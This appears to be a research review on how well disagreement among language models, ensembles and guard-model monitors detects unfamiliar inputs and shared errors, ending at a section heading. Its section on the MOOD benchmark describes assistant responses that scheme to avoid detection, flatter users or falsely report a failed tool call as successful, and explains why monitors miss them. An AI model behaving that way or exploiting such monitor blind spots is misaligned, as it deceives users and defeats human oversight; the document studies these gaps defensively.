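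Ensemble members from different companies might make more varied mistakes. But companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell which inputs are OOD for a given model. Most studies of language models therefore test whether disagreement flags wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs.

### One model checking another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and used a second model's perplexity to measure how improbable the answer was under that second model. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the second model gives to the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is 2 if every token gets a probability of one half, and 100 if every token gets a probability of one in a hundred.

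On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, this score separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. For one pair of similar-sized models from different developers, the second model's surprise reached 0.90, while the first model's entropy was no better than chance at 0.50. A model has low entropy when it is confidently wrong, but another model may not make the same mistake.

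The benefit varied by task. On trivia questions with an accompanying passage, one small model's own perplexity detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.81, while a larger model's perplexity on the same answers reached only 0.69. All seven models that Gorbett and Jana tested were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters.

### The rate of false agreement

A second model can't expose a mistake that it also makes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) derive how often two models make the same mistake when all the claims they judge are false. Let E₁ be 1 if the first model wrongly accepts a claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. Their averages, p₁ and p₂, are the models' error rates. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate,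 FA.

The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. FA cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates.

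Suppose two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 100 and the second accepts 50. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 5 claims, a false-agreement rate of 0.5%. The first model rejects the other 45 claims that the second accepts, so disagreement exposes 90% of the second model's errors. But if all 50 of the second model's errors are among the first model's 100, the false-agreement rate is 5% and disagreement exposes none of the 50, even though each model's error rate is unchanged.

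Disagreement can fail completely even when the correlation is below 1. The standard deviations here are 0.300 and 0.218, so FA reaches its maximum of 5% when ρ is about 0.69. Even at ρ = 0.3, FA is 2.5%, so disagreement exposes only about half of the better model's errors.

Choosing a second model with less correlated errors doesn't always help either. If a developer replaces the 10% model with one that has a 20% error rate and an error correlation of only 0.2 with the better model, the false-agreement rate rises slightly, to 2.7%.

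### Models from different developers

Two models that wrongly accept the same false claim make the same mistake, but when a question has several wrong answers, both can be wrong and still disagree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree when both are wrong, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards.

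Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Still, a disagreement flag would have missed a large share of these joint errors.

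After accounting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a much bigger difference on Helm. Their fitted equation predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so they may be wrong together less often, but when both are wrong, they are less likely to disagree and reveal the mistake.

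Agreement seems to have kept rising since then. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that its measure of excess agreement rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. Agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so some of the increase may come from models getting better. The newer models were also more often large and closed, so the effect of age is hard to isolate.

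Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets. The datasets covered simple factual statements, common misconceptions, yes-or-no reading questions, inferences from one sentence to another, and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

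They obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. One used the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values to tell true claims from false ones. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average internal values for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups of values. The table gives the probe results.

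| Probe and pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation for both probes but hardly changed false agreement. One reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest comes from the product of the error rates. Another is that two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement for logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families, while for mass-mean probes it stayed at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them.

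False-agreement rates varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Developers would therefore learn more by measuring the errors shared by the models they plan to use than by checking that the models come from different companies.

Reading internal values with mass-mean probes instead of reading answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% when Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the two methods to accept claims equally often. Nearly all of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The independence term p₁p₂ fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better reader's errors on average.

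### Adding more models

The easiest way to get many answers to a question is to ask one model repeatedly. Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the model's answers to a question matched, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Differences between repeated answers can reveal that a model is unsure, but a model that has learned a mistake will tend to repeat it.

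Panels of different models do better, though not by as much as their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. There were 1,000 sentence pairs, and the correct label for each was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

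k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with this correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so they all gave the same wrong label on 29. On the other 22 of the 51, they split between the two wrong labels, so a disagreement flag could still have caught the mistake.

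Treating any dissent among the judges as a warning would catch about 90% of the majority vote's errors, since the judges were unanimous on only 29 of the roughly 280 items it got wrong. But it would also flag 681 of the 1,000 items, including about 430 on which the majority was right. Kohli chose a third of the items because human labellers had disagreed on them most, which probably made dissent more common than it would be on ordinary questions.

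Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including leading models of mid-2026, from 21 developers. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

Chen explains such results with a simple model of errors. A fraction π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability a. The chance that all m models are wrong is then

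π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

If all models fail on the same 5% of questions (π) and each independently fails on 20% of the rest (a), two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions and five are all wrong on about 5.03%. Adding more models can lower the rate by only another 0.03 points, because they would also fail on the shared 5%.

Correlations between pairs of models can't reveal this limit. Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions and get 50 wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on 25. All three might fail together on 25 questions, and each might fail alone on a different 25. Or each pair might fail together on a different 25 questions while the third model is right, with all three right on the remaining 25. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases, but all three models are wrong together on 25 questions in the first case and on none in the second. On the mathematics problems,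 Chen found that pairwise correlations predicted an all-wrong rate of about 2%, less than half the actual rate.

Question format also mattered. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. But when Chen removed the options from 79 such questions and asked for written answers, every model was wrong on 10 of them, or 12.7%. Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer, because some models guess correctly. If 52 models guessed independently and at random among four options, they would all be wrong on only about one question in three million.

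These all-wrong rates include questions on which the models gave different wrong answers, and disagreement might still flag some of those questions. The rates are therefore an upper limit on how often all the models gave the same wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions written for the study and checked by legal experts. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

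At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models rarely all agreed on a wrong answer. But they split on 205 of the 305 questions, so a flag raised by any dissent would have stopped about two-thirds of them. A flag that required more dissent would have stopped fewer questions but missed those on which only one or two models were right.

### Shared errors on familiar questions

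Models can make the same error on an input that is not OOD. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. One depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended, so it was clearly unfamiliar material. Two others referred to a document that the models had not been given. In two more, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to pick a specific option instead. Another question was faulty, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

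Models can also share errors when grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include shared training, unstated grading conventions, and disagreement among the human raters. The last two would make any judge look wrong.

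Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions that had since been settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation would appear even between forecasters with nothing in common, because some questions are unpredictable. For example, two people who answer "50%" to every question make identical errors, since each error depends only on what happened.

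These studies show that agreement among several models, even models from different companies, is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources. There is even less reason to treat five copies of one network, trained on the same data, as independent. The studies don't show how many OOD inputs a disagreement flag would miss, because the models' errors could be more or less correlated on unfamiliar inputs than on the questions tested.

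### Looking for shared errors without the answers

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of the false agreement between models without knowing which claims are false. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, both have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs for which this happens is the consistency floor, and the false-agreement rate can't be lower.

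Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so nobody can distinguish them from correct answers without knowing the truth.

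The floor works best on models that contradict themselves often. It accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement when Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own answers, but many models were biased towards saying "Yes", and correcting for this bias lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For probes, the floor accounted for only 5% to 39% of false agreement on three of the four datasets that had suitable pairs. A model trained to be consistent could have a floor near zero and still share many errors with another model.

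The floor is also a rate for a whole set of claims, and it doesn't identify the consistent shared errors. To look for those, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal values of both models. Given claims that both models' probes had accepted, it ranked them by how likely they were to be false. With mass-mean probes, its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it had been trained on, but 0.64 on datasets it had not seen. With logistic probes, it fell from 0.73 to 0.66. On some unseen data it did worse than chance, so reviewers who followed its ranking would have started with the claims that were more likely to be true.

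Like the flag it was meant to supplement, this detector works less well on unfamiliar data. A simpler score held up better in one case. For each claim, it measures how close the less confident of the two logistic probes is to changing its verdict. This score reached an AUROC of 0.77 and needed no examples of false agreement, although training the probes required labelled claims. Detectors that used one model's internal values did as well as those that used both, because the shared errors left traces in each model separately.

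### Monitors and unfamiliar failures

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of monitors on inputs known to be unfamiliar. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), uses guard models, classifiers that read a conversation and estimate how likely it is to be unsafe.

Existing guard models were trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out the failures they planned to test. These guard models started from ordinary pretrained language models, whose training data may have described such failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters less, because guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

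Four of the seven test sets have unfamiliar prompts, which involve attempts to get around a model's safety training, two kinds of deception about the use of software tools, and insecure code. The other three have familiar prompts but unfamiliar responses, in which the assistant schemes to avoid detection, flatters the user to an extreme, or tries to control what the user does. An eighth set contains harmless conversations translated into Swahili, to measure how often a monitor flags something merely because it is unusual.

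Feng and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. They tried four OOD detectors: an ensemble of five guard models, perplexity, Mahalanobis distance, and a language model asked to rate its own uncertainty. Perplexity came from a model trained on safe conversations, and Mahalanobis distance measured how far a model's internal values for a conversation were from those for safe ones. The table gives results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flagged, averaged over the seven test sets.

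| Monitor | Recall | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five guard models | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The best combination raised recall by about 7 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 39% to 45%). The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, but slightly better with a different base model, Qwen2.5 7B (33.5% against 32.0%). Training five guard models instead of one therefore made little difference.

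However, Feng and colleagues followed earlier work on ensembles of reward models and used the highest score from any of the five members, which does not measure disagreement alone. A conversation gets an ensemble score of 0.9 if one guard model gives it 0.9 and the other four give it 0.1, but also if all five give it 0.9. Variance would separate these two cases and might have produced a different result, but the members' outputs were highly correlated, so there would have been little variance to detect. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of ordinary conversations, which requires a higher threshold and may explain why five guard models caught fewer failures than one.

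A single guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, and the ensemble caught 90.3%. On insecure code, both had a recall of 0.0%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it only to 1.8%. No monitor based on Gemma 2 9B reached 20% on insecure code or on either kind of deception about tools.

Such failures can get past every member of the ensemble. For example, calls to software tools always succeeded in the training data, and the conversations containing them were labeled safe. In one test set, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. A guard model that has learned to treat tool calls as safe will accept this conversation, and five guard models trained on the same data can all learn the same rule.

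Larger guard models helped, but less than adding a different kind of detector. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, had a recall of 36.7%. A guard model about 20 times larger reached 36.0% on its own.

Mahalanobis distance caught more failures partly because it responds to anything unusual, and it also flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. When Feng and colleagues added just 20 safe Swahili conversations to its comparison data, that share fell to 7.6%, while recall stayed at 44.8%. Developers can make this kind of correction after they find a harmless type of input that the monitor keeps flagging, but they get no such prompt when it misses an input.

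## What happens when an unfamiliar input is missed

The fourth premise of the argument for the flag is that the fallback prevents harm. When an input is missed, the flag doesn't trigger the fallback, so the fallback can't prevent harm. Even when the flag does trigger the fallback, some of the harm may still happen.

### From a missed input to a side effect

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on surfaces that held only mugs and ingredients. When deployed, it encounters a surface with a vase on it. The training data are compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot cannot tell which action is correct.

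Plaut discusses a single robot, but an ensemble could have the same gap. Suppose five trained copies each output a path for the arm, and the flag compares them. Nothing in training made the path depend on any other object, so all five may output the path they would use on a clear surface, which goes through the vase. The disagreement score would then stay low, and the robot would move its arm at normal speed and break the vase. The broken vase is a side effect, an unintended change caused by the system's actions while pursuing its task. The coffee may still be perfect, so a test that checks only the coffee would miss the problem.

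The copies might also output different paths, for example if some misclassify the vase as a mug. The flag could then stop the arm in time.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested the early part of this chain in a simulation where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted how each action would change the scene. Khan and Šiljak altered the simulated world partway through each run and compared the result with an otherwise identical run without the change. A value of 1 in the table means the two runs did not differ. Physical error is the distance between the block's predicted and true positions, and surprise is the gap between the predicted image features and those of the actual image.

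| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Pusher grips the block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the networks' errors nearly tripled while their disagreement fell. A flag with a 5% false-alarm rate caught only 2% of the slippery runs. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

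Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the networks' reliance on the pusher's velocity, which they receive directly. The networks do not use the block's responses to earlier pushes, where a change in friction would show up. A more varied ensemble would probably not help, because its members would also fail to use those responses. The three networks were trained much less than the published model they imitate, but Khan and Šiljak also checked the main explanation on that model. A script moved the pusher, so the experiment measured wrong predictions, not the accidents that a robot relying on them might cause.

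### Where the chain can be interrupted

A separate detector could compare the camera image with the training images before the robot plans anything. It might flag a vase, but it would miss a slippery floor that looks like a dry one.

Developers can also limit how the robot acts. If it moves slowly and stops at the first unexpected contact, it may nudge the vase without breaking it. This protection doesn't require the robot to recognise anything as unfamiliar, but the robot takes longer with every cup of coffee.

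After an action, the system can compare the result with its prediction. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested both this approach and ensemble disagreement on agents in simulated control tasks. One detector measured how much several networks disagreed about what would happen next. Another measured the error in a single network's prediction (the surprise column). The table gives their AUROCs for detecting faults in two tasks, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed arm.

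| Task and fault | Disagreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, delayed observations | 0.518 | 0.688 |
| Spacecraft, every movement scaled up | 0.536 | 0.686 |
| Spacecraft, scaling that grows gradually | 0.526 | 0.633 |
| Arm, every movement scaled up | 0.587 | 0.868 |
| Arm, scaling that grows gradually | 0.563 | 0.798 |

Disagreement was close to chance on all five. It was much better at detecting noisy sensors, missing readings, abrupt shifts in the observations and stuck controls, with an average AUROC of 0.864 across six tasks, but prediction error scored higher, at 0.911.

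A system can measure prediction error only after it acts, which is too late if the first movement breaks the vase. Prediction error is more useful when damage builds up over several steps. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent robot controllers can often handle brief and mild OOD situations, but that several OOD observations in a row are likely to produce errors that compound until the robot can't recover. An alarm in the first few steps could still prevent that.

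### What the absence of a flag is worth

Suppose 1% of a system's inputs are OOD, and the flag misses 60% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs. The counts for 100,000 inputs are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| In-distribution | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,350 | 94,650 | 100,000 |

Of all inputs, 1% are OOD. A flag raises the probability that an input is OOD to 400/5,350, or about 7.5%, which is about 7.5 times the base rate. The absence of a flag lowers it only to 600/94,650, or about 0.63%. Since 99% of all inputs are ordinary, an operator gains little reassurance from knowing that 99.4% of unflagged inputs are ordinary.

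In general, if a fraction π of inputs is OOD, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

P(OOD | no flag) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Mutual information probably missed 79% of unfamiliar inputs in the ImageNet tests by Xia and Bouganis. At that miss rate, the absence of a flag lowers the probability that an input is unfamiliar only from 1% to 0.83%. At a miss rate of 95%, the probability stays at 1%, so the flag is useless.

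A flag can also be misleading if it is raised less often on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones. Khan and Šiljak's flag missed 98% of the slippery runs. If 1% of a robot's runs were on slippery floors and the rest were ordinary, the probability of a slippery floor would be 0.4% for a flagged run and 1.03% for an unflagged one.

### Expected harm

The expected harm per input from missed OOD inputs is the frequency of OOD inputs times the miss rate times the average harm per miss. In the example above, 1% of inputs are OOD and 60% of those are missed, so 0.6% of all inputs are missed OOD inputs. If each miss costs $100 on average, the expected harm is 60 cents per input, or $60,000 for 100,000 inputs.

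That average can depend almost entirely on a few rare cases. Suppose the coffee robot meets 1,000 unfamiliar scenes. In 990 of them, a miss causes a spill that costs $10, and in the other 10 it destroys an antique worth $10,000. With a miss rate of 60%, the expected cost is $5,940 from spills and $60,000 from antiques, so 1% of the scenes account for 91% of the expected harm. Catching all the spill scenes would save less than $6,000 but greatly improve AUROC and FPR@95, because both metrics count all OOD inputs equally. Catching one more antique scene would save $10,000 and barely change either metric.

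Money can also understate harm that nobody can undo. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible", because people can make up for some errors that they can't reverse. For example, nobody can unbreak a vase, but the owner may be happy with a new one. To show why irreparable errors are different, Plaut describes an agent that must choose between two actions without knowing where they lead. One gives it a reward of 1 at every later step and the other gives it 0 for ever. If the agent could switch after one bad step, a wrong choice would cost it 1. If it can't switch, the same choice costs it 1,000 over 1,000 steps, and it can't use what it has learned. (There are algorithms with guarantees for agents that can ask for help in such situations.)

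Misses can also come in clusters. If 1,000 OOD inputs are unrelated and the flag misses each with probability 60%, it will usually miss between 570 and 630 of them. If all 1,000 instead come from one new hospital scanner and the ensemble treats them alike, there is a 60% chance that the flag misses all of them and a 40% chance that it misses none. The average is 600 in both cases, but the expected harm is higher in the second if harm grows faster than the number of misses, for instance because a hospital can correct a few wrong treatments but not hundreds.

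The number of misses depends on how soon someone notices them. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports on 18 breast cancers that screening with an AI tool missed and that were diagnosed a median of 239 days after the negative screen. The tool did not use a disagreement flag, but the delay illustrates how long a medical error can stay hidden. A system that made the same mistake ten times a day would make it 2,390 times in 239 days. Mistakes can also become more frequent if a system's choices lead it towards inputs that its models get wrong.

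### Agents that ask for help too late

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, and a trained agent collects it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin, the agent still jumps over walls and avoids enemies, but ignores the coin and heads for the right-hand wall. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not in use.

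Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask a supervisor for help. At each time step, the agent computed a score, and if the score crossed a threshold, the supervisor's action replaced the agent's own. Some versions of the score measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Another came from Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that fits the smallest possible sphere around a network's internal values for training observations, then measures how far the values for a new observation are from the centre. These experiments did not test ensemble disagreement.

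Asking for help improved the agent's performance, but the detectors mostly triggered requests after the agent had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked as well or better. Trinh and colleagues examined the agent's internal state and found that it did not seem to represent the coin at all, so a detector that relied on that state could not react to the coin's new position. Such a detector could react later, perhaps because the agent had rarely stood at the right-hand wall without a coin during training.

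A later version of the study, by Czempin and others (2026), did test an ensemble, and Plaut summarises the results. In this version, the supervisor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow coin is a subtler change than those in most OOD research. Plaut does not explain in the summary how the ensemble was scored, so it's unclear whether another measure of disagreement would have worked better.

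The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked at every step with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, for example, the agent has a 26% chance of asking by step 30 and a 95% chance by step 300. An agent that happens to run into the coin usually finishes before asking, while one that misses the coin keeps going until it asks.

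This works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall at step 30 killed the agent, the 1% rule would bring help in time in only about a quarter of levels. Other wrong goals are harmful. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained alongside an expert learned to follow its partner through coloured spheres instead of learning the right order to visit them. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and got a large negative reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

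In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods, none using an ensemble, for deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 simulated environments, including CoinRun. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. In 10 environments, a controller that had trained with the expert on the test tasks did substantially better, so the expert could help, but the methods asked at the wrong times.

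### When a person takes over

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a system catches all of its own errors and passes those cases to a person. They gave 259 clinicians written descriptions of hospital patients who were short of breath and asked the clinicians to treat them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. An AI model gave a score for each disease. For one group of clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message saying that the model was deferring to the clinician.

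On these predictions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong answer. Hiding the wrong answers only partly restored their accuracy. Clinicians who saw the deferral message also left diseases untreated more often than without AI, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the disease was absent. For these patients, undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment.

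The expected-harm formula therefore needs a second term for inputs that the flag catches. If m is the fraction of OOD inputs missed, h is the average harm from a missed input, and g is the average harm that remains after the fallback handles a caught one, the expected harm per OOD input is mh + (1 − m)g. Suppose h is $100 and g is $40. A flag that misses 60% of OOD inputs leaves an expected harm of $76, and a perfect flag still leaves $40.

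The wording of a deferral matters too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people doing a task with wildlife conservation data became significantly more accurate when they knew the system had deferred but could not see its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians the same kind of information and found more undertreatment. One difference is that their system hid some predictions for a patient while showing others, so clinicians may have inferred something from the missing ones.

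### Less checking of unflagged inputs

People may check a system's output less carefully when they expect a flag to warn them of problems. The drop from 62% to 50% shows that clinicians can follow wrong advice, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether clinicians trust advice more when no warning appears.

A flag can do more harm than good if it replaces checking every output. Suppose a system mishandles 1,000 OOD inputs, and staff who check everything catch half of the errors. The developers add a flag that misses 60% of these inputs, and staff stop checking anything it doesn't flag. Even if they correct every flagged error, they now catch 400 instead of 500. With this miss rate, the flag helps only if the checking it replaces caught fewer than 40% of the errors.

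Breast screening results suggest that people may rely on the absence of a warning, but don't show how much. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI tool read the scans first and a human read them second. The human missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 32 of these, the AI tool had missed it too. The lack of a warning may have reassured the human, or those cancers may just have been hard to see. In the other 13, the AI tool had correctly marked the cancer and the human dismissed the warning.

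### Wrong labels in later training data

Missed inputs could also make the next version of a system worse, though none of the studies above measured this. Developers may save a system's inputs and outputs as new training examples. People correct the flagged examples, but the missed ones keep the ensemble's wrong answers.

In the example with 100,000 inputs, only 600 of the 94,650 unflagged examples are OOD, but even this small share (fewer than 1%) can mislead the next ensemble if the examples are alike. Suppose that all 1,000 OOD inputs show the same new skin disease, and that the ensemble labels it eczema whenever the flag misses it. If the developers correct the 400 flagged pictures, the new training set contains 1,000 pictures of the disease, 600 of them labelled eczema. Every member of the next ensemble learns from those labels, so when shown the disease, they may all give eczema a probability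 of about 60%. If the developers instead leave out the flagged pictures, all the remaining pictures of the disease have the wrong label, and the members could confidently agree on eczema. In both cases the disease is now in the training data and is no longer OOD, so even a perfect OOD detector would not flag it.

### Late flags

A detector can flag a problem too late. Mittag and colleagues measured how many steps each detector took to raise its first alarm after a fault began. Ensemble disagreement took 27.1 steps on average, compared with 11.8 for prediction error and 11.1 for the fastest detector. Twenty-seven steps is about half a second for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, and nearly a month for a system that makes one a day.

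Some of these alarms probably went off by chance. Each threshold let about 5% of normal steps trigger an alarm, and an alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would take only 20 steps on average, so a short average delay doesn't prove that a detector responded to the fault. Disagreement was not necessarily slower than chance, because real alarms tend to cluster and runs in which a detector never raised an alarm increased its average delay.

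### The price of a lower threshold

Suppose developers lower the threshold, which cuts the miss rate from 60% to 30% but raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Out of 100,000 inputs, flags rise from 5,350 to 20,500 and caught OOD inputs rise from 400 to 700. Each additional catch requires about 50 more reviews. At $5 per review, the change is worthwhile only if each additional catch prevents more than about $250 of harm.

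The calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally careful with nearly four times as much work. If they recognised 95% of the OOD inputs at the old threshold, they found 380. At the new threshold, they would have to recognise about 54% of the 700 to find as many. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can teach operators to disregard alerts, and Danesh and colleagues warn that frequent requests for help can burden experts, but neither study measured these effects. In Mittag and colleagues' simulations, a disagreement threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would also have flagged 34.5% of normal ones.

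False alarms can also lead reviewers to make new mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. A disagreement flag doesn't point to a particular abnormality, so it may mislead people less.

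### Harm outside the laboratory

Distribution shift has contributed to real harm. Plaut cites the 2018 collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to US investigators, one cause was that the car could not identify a pedestrian crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Plaut also cites pneumonia detectors that performed worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and face classifiers that performed poorly on non-Caucasian faces because their training data contained too few such faces.

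Plaut does not link any of these cases to a disagreement flag, and none of the other studies cited here documents harm caused by a deployed flag missing an input. This is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because investigators would need a record of each ensemble member's prediction to blame false agreement for an accident, and some systems may keep only the average.

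## When a system seeks out inputs on which its models agree

Most of the miss rates given so far come from fixed test sets, which researchers assembled without looking at the ensemble's scores. But many systems choose their own inputs or outputs. A chatbot may generate many answers and return the highest-scoring one, and a robot may search for the action with the best predicted result. If some errors raise the score, a search will find them more often than a random sample would.

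Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a mistake that makes every scoring model rate them above any sound answer. These answers make up only 1% of a random test set, but if the chatbot generates 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score, it has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of returning one of them. The scoring models all give that answer a high score, so a disagreement flag misses it.

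### How a penalty on disagreement can select a shared error

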